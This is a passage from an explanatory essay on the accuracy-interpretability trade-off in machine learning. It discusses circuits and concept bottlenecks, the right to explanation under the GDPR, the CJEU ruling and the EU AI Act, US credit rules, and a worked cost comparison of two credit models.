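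A fair ranking would require one measure for all three. The number of edges in a circuit would favour the sparse models, and the share of a prediction from named concepts would favour Steerling-8B. A more neutral measure might be how well people can predict each model's response to a changed input, which Gao and colleagues tested with the long lists.

### Is a concept or a circuit as good as a coefficient?

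In the estate agent's formula, a buyer could measure floor area, and its weight of 2 applied equally to every flat. A concept's weight in Steerling-8B is also the same in every text. If the concept "medical emergency" adds a certain amount to the score of the word "ambulance" in one text, it adds the same amount in any other text where the concept is equally strong.

A concept bottleneck provides coefficients for the model's last step, but the inputs to that step, the concept strengths, still need explaining because they are the output of a network with billions of parameters. A user who sees a strength of 0.9 can't tell from the bottleneck why it wasn't 0.1. Changing one word in the prompt may change the strengths of hundreds of concepts at once, and the only way to find out is to run the model again.

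A circuit begins with the actual input. The quotation-mark circuit shows how the model gets from the opening mark to the closing one, with no opaque step between them. But it describes the model only on text like the examples used to find it, and 32 of the 41 edges around it have roles that its description doesn't cover. The linear model's weight on floor area, by contrast, applies to every input that model can receive.

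The circuit shows a reader how the attention head finds the opening quotation mark wherever it is, which no coefficient in a linear model could describe. A linear model with one weight for each word position would have to learn separately what a double quotation mark means in the third position, the fourth and so on.

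## For which purposes does the loss matter?

People want explanations of models for different reasons, so an explanation that satisfies someone refused a loan may be no use to a physicist. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, argue that accuracy and interpretability involve a real trade-off only if nobody can have both and each option is worse than the other in some way that matters. They also argue that analysts can sometimes avoid the moral or social judgement that many philosophers think such a choice always needs. Once analysts specify where and for what purpose they will use the model, they may find that one model meets both demands or that one option is clearly better for that purpose.

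### Contesting a decision

An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court that heard her case saw clear signs that the agency's information was wrong, because that information suggested her credit standing was very good.

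To contest the decision, she needs to know which facts the agency used, so that she can correct any mistakes, and how those facts led to the refusal. A local explanation is enough, but it must be faithful, or she may dispute a fact that did not affect the decision.

A lender that uses a deep network can partly explain a decision to a rejected applicant. The lender can list the inputs, then change one and run the network again to find out whether she would have been approved with a different value. Feature attributions are less dependable, because they may not show whether a change would raise or lower the score.

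The Vienna court's expert wanted the agency to disclose the woman's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. A points table or an explainable boosting machine could meet this request, since both assign one value to each interval. A deep network has a formula but no separate value for each factor, so a lender using one could not supply everything the expert wanted.

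### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a ruling that extended this right to credit scores when another company "draws strongly" on them.

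The Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what the agency had to disclose. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form that lets them contest the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A bank therefore can't meet its duty just by publishing a network's weights, and a long linear formula might also fail.

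The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so some post-hoc methods could satisfy the ruling. But a surrogate that matches the scores for different reasons would not describe the principles actually applied. It is unclear whether a list of feature attributions would be enough.

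A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority could read a linear model's formula, but it would mostly have to test a network on chosen inputs.

The EU AI Act's Article 86 creates a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions in certain high-risk uses that significantly affect a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could cover a decision by a loan officer who relies on a score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

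It is less clear when people can start using this right. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify high-risk systems and set most duties for them. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The amendments did not change Article 86, and the law firm Steptoe writes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that duties they don't address keep their original dates. The right has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them don't apply yet, so its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

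The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that installed a network in 2026 and left it unchanged might therefore never owe customers an explanation under the AI Act, though it could still owe them one under the GDPR. Where Article 86 applies, a post-hoc explanation could describe the system's role, but the article doesn't define the "main elements" of a decision or give a method for finding them in a network.

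In the United States, lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whatever kind of model they use. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to state the principal reasons, and telling an applicant that their score was too low isn't enough. Lenders generally give no more than four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with credit limits.

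That requirement doesn't rule out a deep network, so a lender could use a post-hoc method to find the reasons. But different methods may produce different lists. Even with a linear score, the principal reason can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose an applicant loses 30 points for debt and 25 for a short credit history. The average applicant loses 20 and 5, so the short history accounts for more of the gap. The average approved applicant loses 5 and 2, so debt accounts for more of that gap. Anyone can check both calculations for a linear score, but a lender using a network must also show that its explanation method describes the model correctly.

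### Finding faults before use

An engineer checking a model before release may not know what kind of fault to look for, so they need a global explanation. Gambhir and colleagues note that an interpretable system is easier to diagnose and debug. A generalized additive model provides a global explanation because a doctor can examine every curve, as in the pneumonia case.

Testing alone can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one case in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 cases has about a 10% chance of including an affected case. An unexpected bump in a curve might reveal the fault sooner, but only if the reader recognises the bump as wrong.

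Feature attributions have exposed some faults in deep networks, such as reliance on a watermark, but no current method can list everything a large network has learned.

### Learning about the world

A scientist may care about a model only as a source of knowledge about something else. Gambhir and colleagues argue that a scientific discovery requires people to understand how a model works and to connect what it has learned with existing knowledge. Without that connection, they write, the result is only a "contextless list of numbers, fits, and measurements".

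Physicists ask for less explainability when a network serves as a fast copy of a slow simulation. The copy can be opaque if it accurately reproduces the simulation's results, because physicists already understand the simulation. They still have to test the copy under different conditions to find out where it stops working.

AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a less clear case. Gambhir and colleagues call it extremely difficult to interpret, but its design uses the known fact that parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have related histories of mutation. Biologists can therefore explain why its approach might work, even though they can't follow a prediction through the network.

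The requirement for discovery seems too strict if it covers every use of a model in research. If a network proposes a molecule that kills a bacterium, chemists can make the molecule and test it without knowing why the network chose it. They would have discovered a drug, but they would need more experiments to learn how it works. That would be true even with a readable model, since a linear model can give a large weight to a feature unrelated to the target.

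### Behaving safely in new conditions

To assure people that a model will work in new circumstances, someone has to make a claim about inputs that nobody has tried. Grote and Buchholz point out that guarantees about a learned model depend on conditions such as having enough data that represent the setting where people will use it. A bank entering a recession can't rely on such guarantees if all its records come from years of growth.

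A bank can read a linear model's formula and calculate what the model will do, but it still has to judge whether that behaviour will be appropriate. For example, the bank knows that the formula will keep adding the same number of points for a given income, but not whether income will still predict repayment.

Designers can also guarantee some behaviour without making a network readable. Suppose a designer forces the first-layer weights on income, and all the weights in later layers, to be zero or positive. In a ReLU network, a rise in income then can't lower the output of any hidden unit or the final score, so the network can't penalise any applicant for higher income. The restriction makes the network less flexible, and it works only because the designer can state the desired property exactly.

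The loss of explainability is hardest to make up for when checking whether a language model is safe, because nobody can state "behaves safely" as a simple condition on its weights. Explanations can help. Understanding the bracket-counting circuit let researchers predict a failure on longer lists, but that was one behaviour in a small model. Probes can detect some known dangers in larger models, but researchers can't yet use a network's internals to rule out all the others.

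### Can accuracy justify opacity?

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended the use of opaque models in medicine. Grote and Buchholz quote his view that the most powerful methods gain accuracy but lose access to "the knowledge within the machine". London thought this loss could be acceptable because medicine already relies on treatments that nobody fully understands. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers found out how it relieves pain.

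London argues that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible mechanism is poor evidence that a treatment works, and a well-run trial is much better. By the same reasoning, a hospital should prefer a model that has proved accurate to a less accurate one that doctors can explain. Suppose an opaque model misses 5% of tumours and a readable one misses 10%. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, the readable model would miss 50 more. London also wants hospitals to use such systems only for tasks on which researchers have tested them.

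However, a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, while a model's test accuracy usually measures how well it predicts past outcomes. The pneumonia network did best on past records but could have endangered patients with asthma. An equivalent trial of the model would compare patients whose doctors followed it with patients whose doctors didn't. That might have revealed the danger, but possibly only after the model had harmed some patients. London's argument therefore gives less support for using a model that has been tested only on old records.

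Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of explaining black boxes. Her case is strongest for tabular data, where the loss of accuracy is often small, and for decisions that people contest. A trial could measure how often a credit model is right, but it could not show the woman in Austria whether the model was right about her. Experts can also look for faults in a readable model before it harms anyone.

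London's case is stronger for medical images, where readable models of the pixels are far less accurate and doctors can often check a diagnosis with a biopsy. Neither argument shows that a model will work in new conditions. A trial with one hospital's scanners may not show how well a model will work with another's, and a readable formula may be wrong for patients unlike those in its training data.

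### A choice between two credit models

In an invented example, a bank tests two models on 10,000 applicants. The readable model makes the right decision for 84% of them and a deep network for 86%, so the network makes 200 more correct decisions. The models give different decisions for 1,000 applicants, and the network is correct for 600 of these and the readable model for the other 400. If the bank chooses the network, it will therefore make the wrong decision for 400 people for whom the readable model would have made the right one.

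The value of the 200 extra correct decisions depends on which errors they avoid. Suppose a loan that isn't repaid costs the bank €3,000, and refusing someone who would have repaid costs it €600 in lost profit. Each row below has 200 more correct decisions overall.

| Unpaid loans | Good applicants refused | Value to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 200 fewer | no change | +€600,000 |
| 100 fewer | 100 fewer | +€360,000 |
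| no change | 200 fewer | +€120,000 |
| 100 more | 300 fewer | −€120,000 |

In the last row, the network is more accurate but loses money. The bank could reduce that loss by approving fewer people, but this might also reduce the network's lead in accuracy. That lead is uncertain, because a bank doesn't usually find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Appeals also affect the comparison. Suppose each model refuses 100 good applicants because their records contain mistakes. The readable model's reasons help 60 of them find and correct the mistake, while explanations of the network help 20. The network's lead then falls from 200 correct decisions to 160, which costs the bank 40 × €600 = €24,000. Better explanations of the network would reduce this loss.

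Suppose checking and monitoring the network costs €150,000 more. The bank estimates that a serious fault has a 5% chance of going unnoticed in the network and a 1% chance in the readable model. If such a fault would cost €2 million, the extra expected loss is 4% of that, or €80,000. Together with the appeals, these costs come to €254,000. The network is still worth €106,000 more to the bank if the errors it avoids are split evenly between the two kinds, but €134,000 less if they all concern good applicants.

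A much larger gain in accuracy could easily outweigh these costs. If the lead were ten percentage points, split evenly, the extra correct decisions would be worth €1.8 million.

The calculation so far leaves out what a refusal costs the applicant. If the bank counts this as €2,000, each good applicant refused costs €2,600 in total. If all 200 extra correct decisions concern good applicants, they are now worth €520,000, and the 40 lost corrections cost €104,000. After the costs of monitoring and faults, the network has a net benefit of €186,000 instead of a net loss of €134,000. Counting the applicants' losses favours the network in this case, even though its explanations are worse. But the bank can't get the €2,000 figure from its repayment records, so it still has to make a value judgement after specifying the model's purpose.
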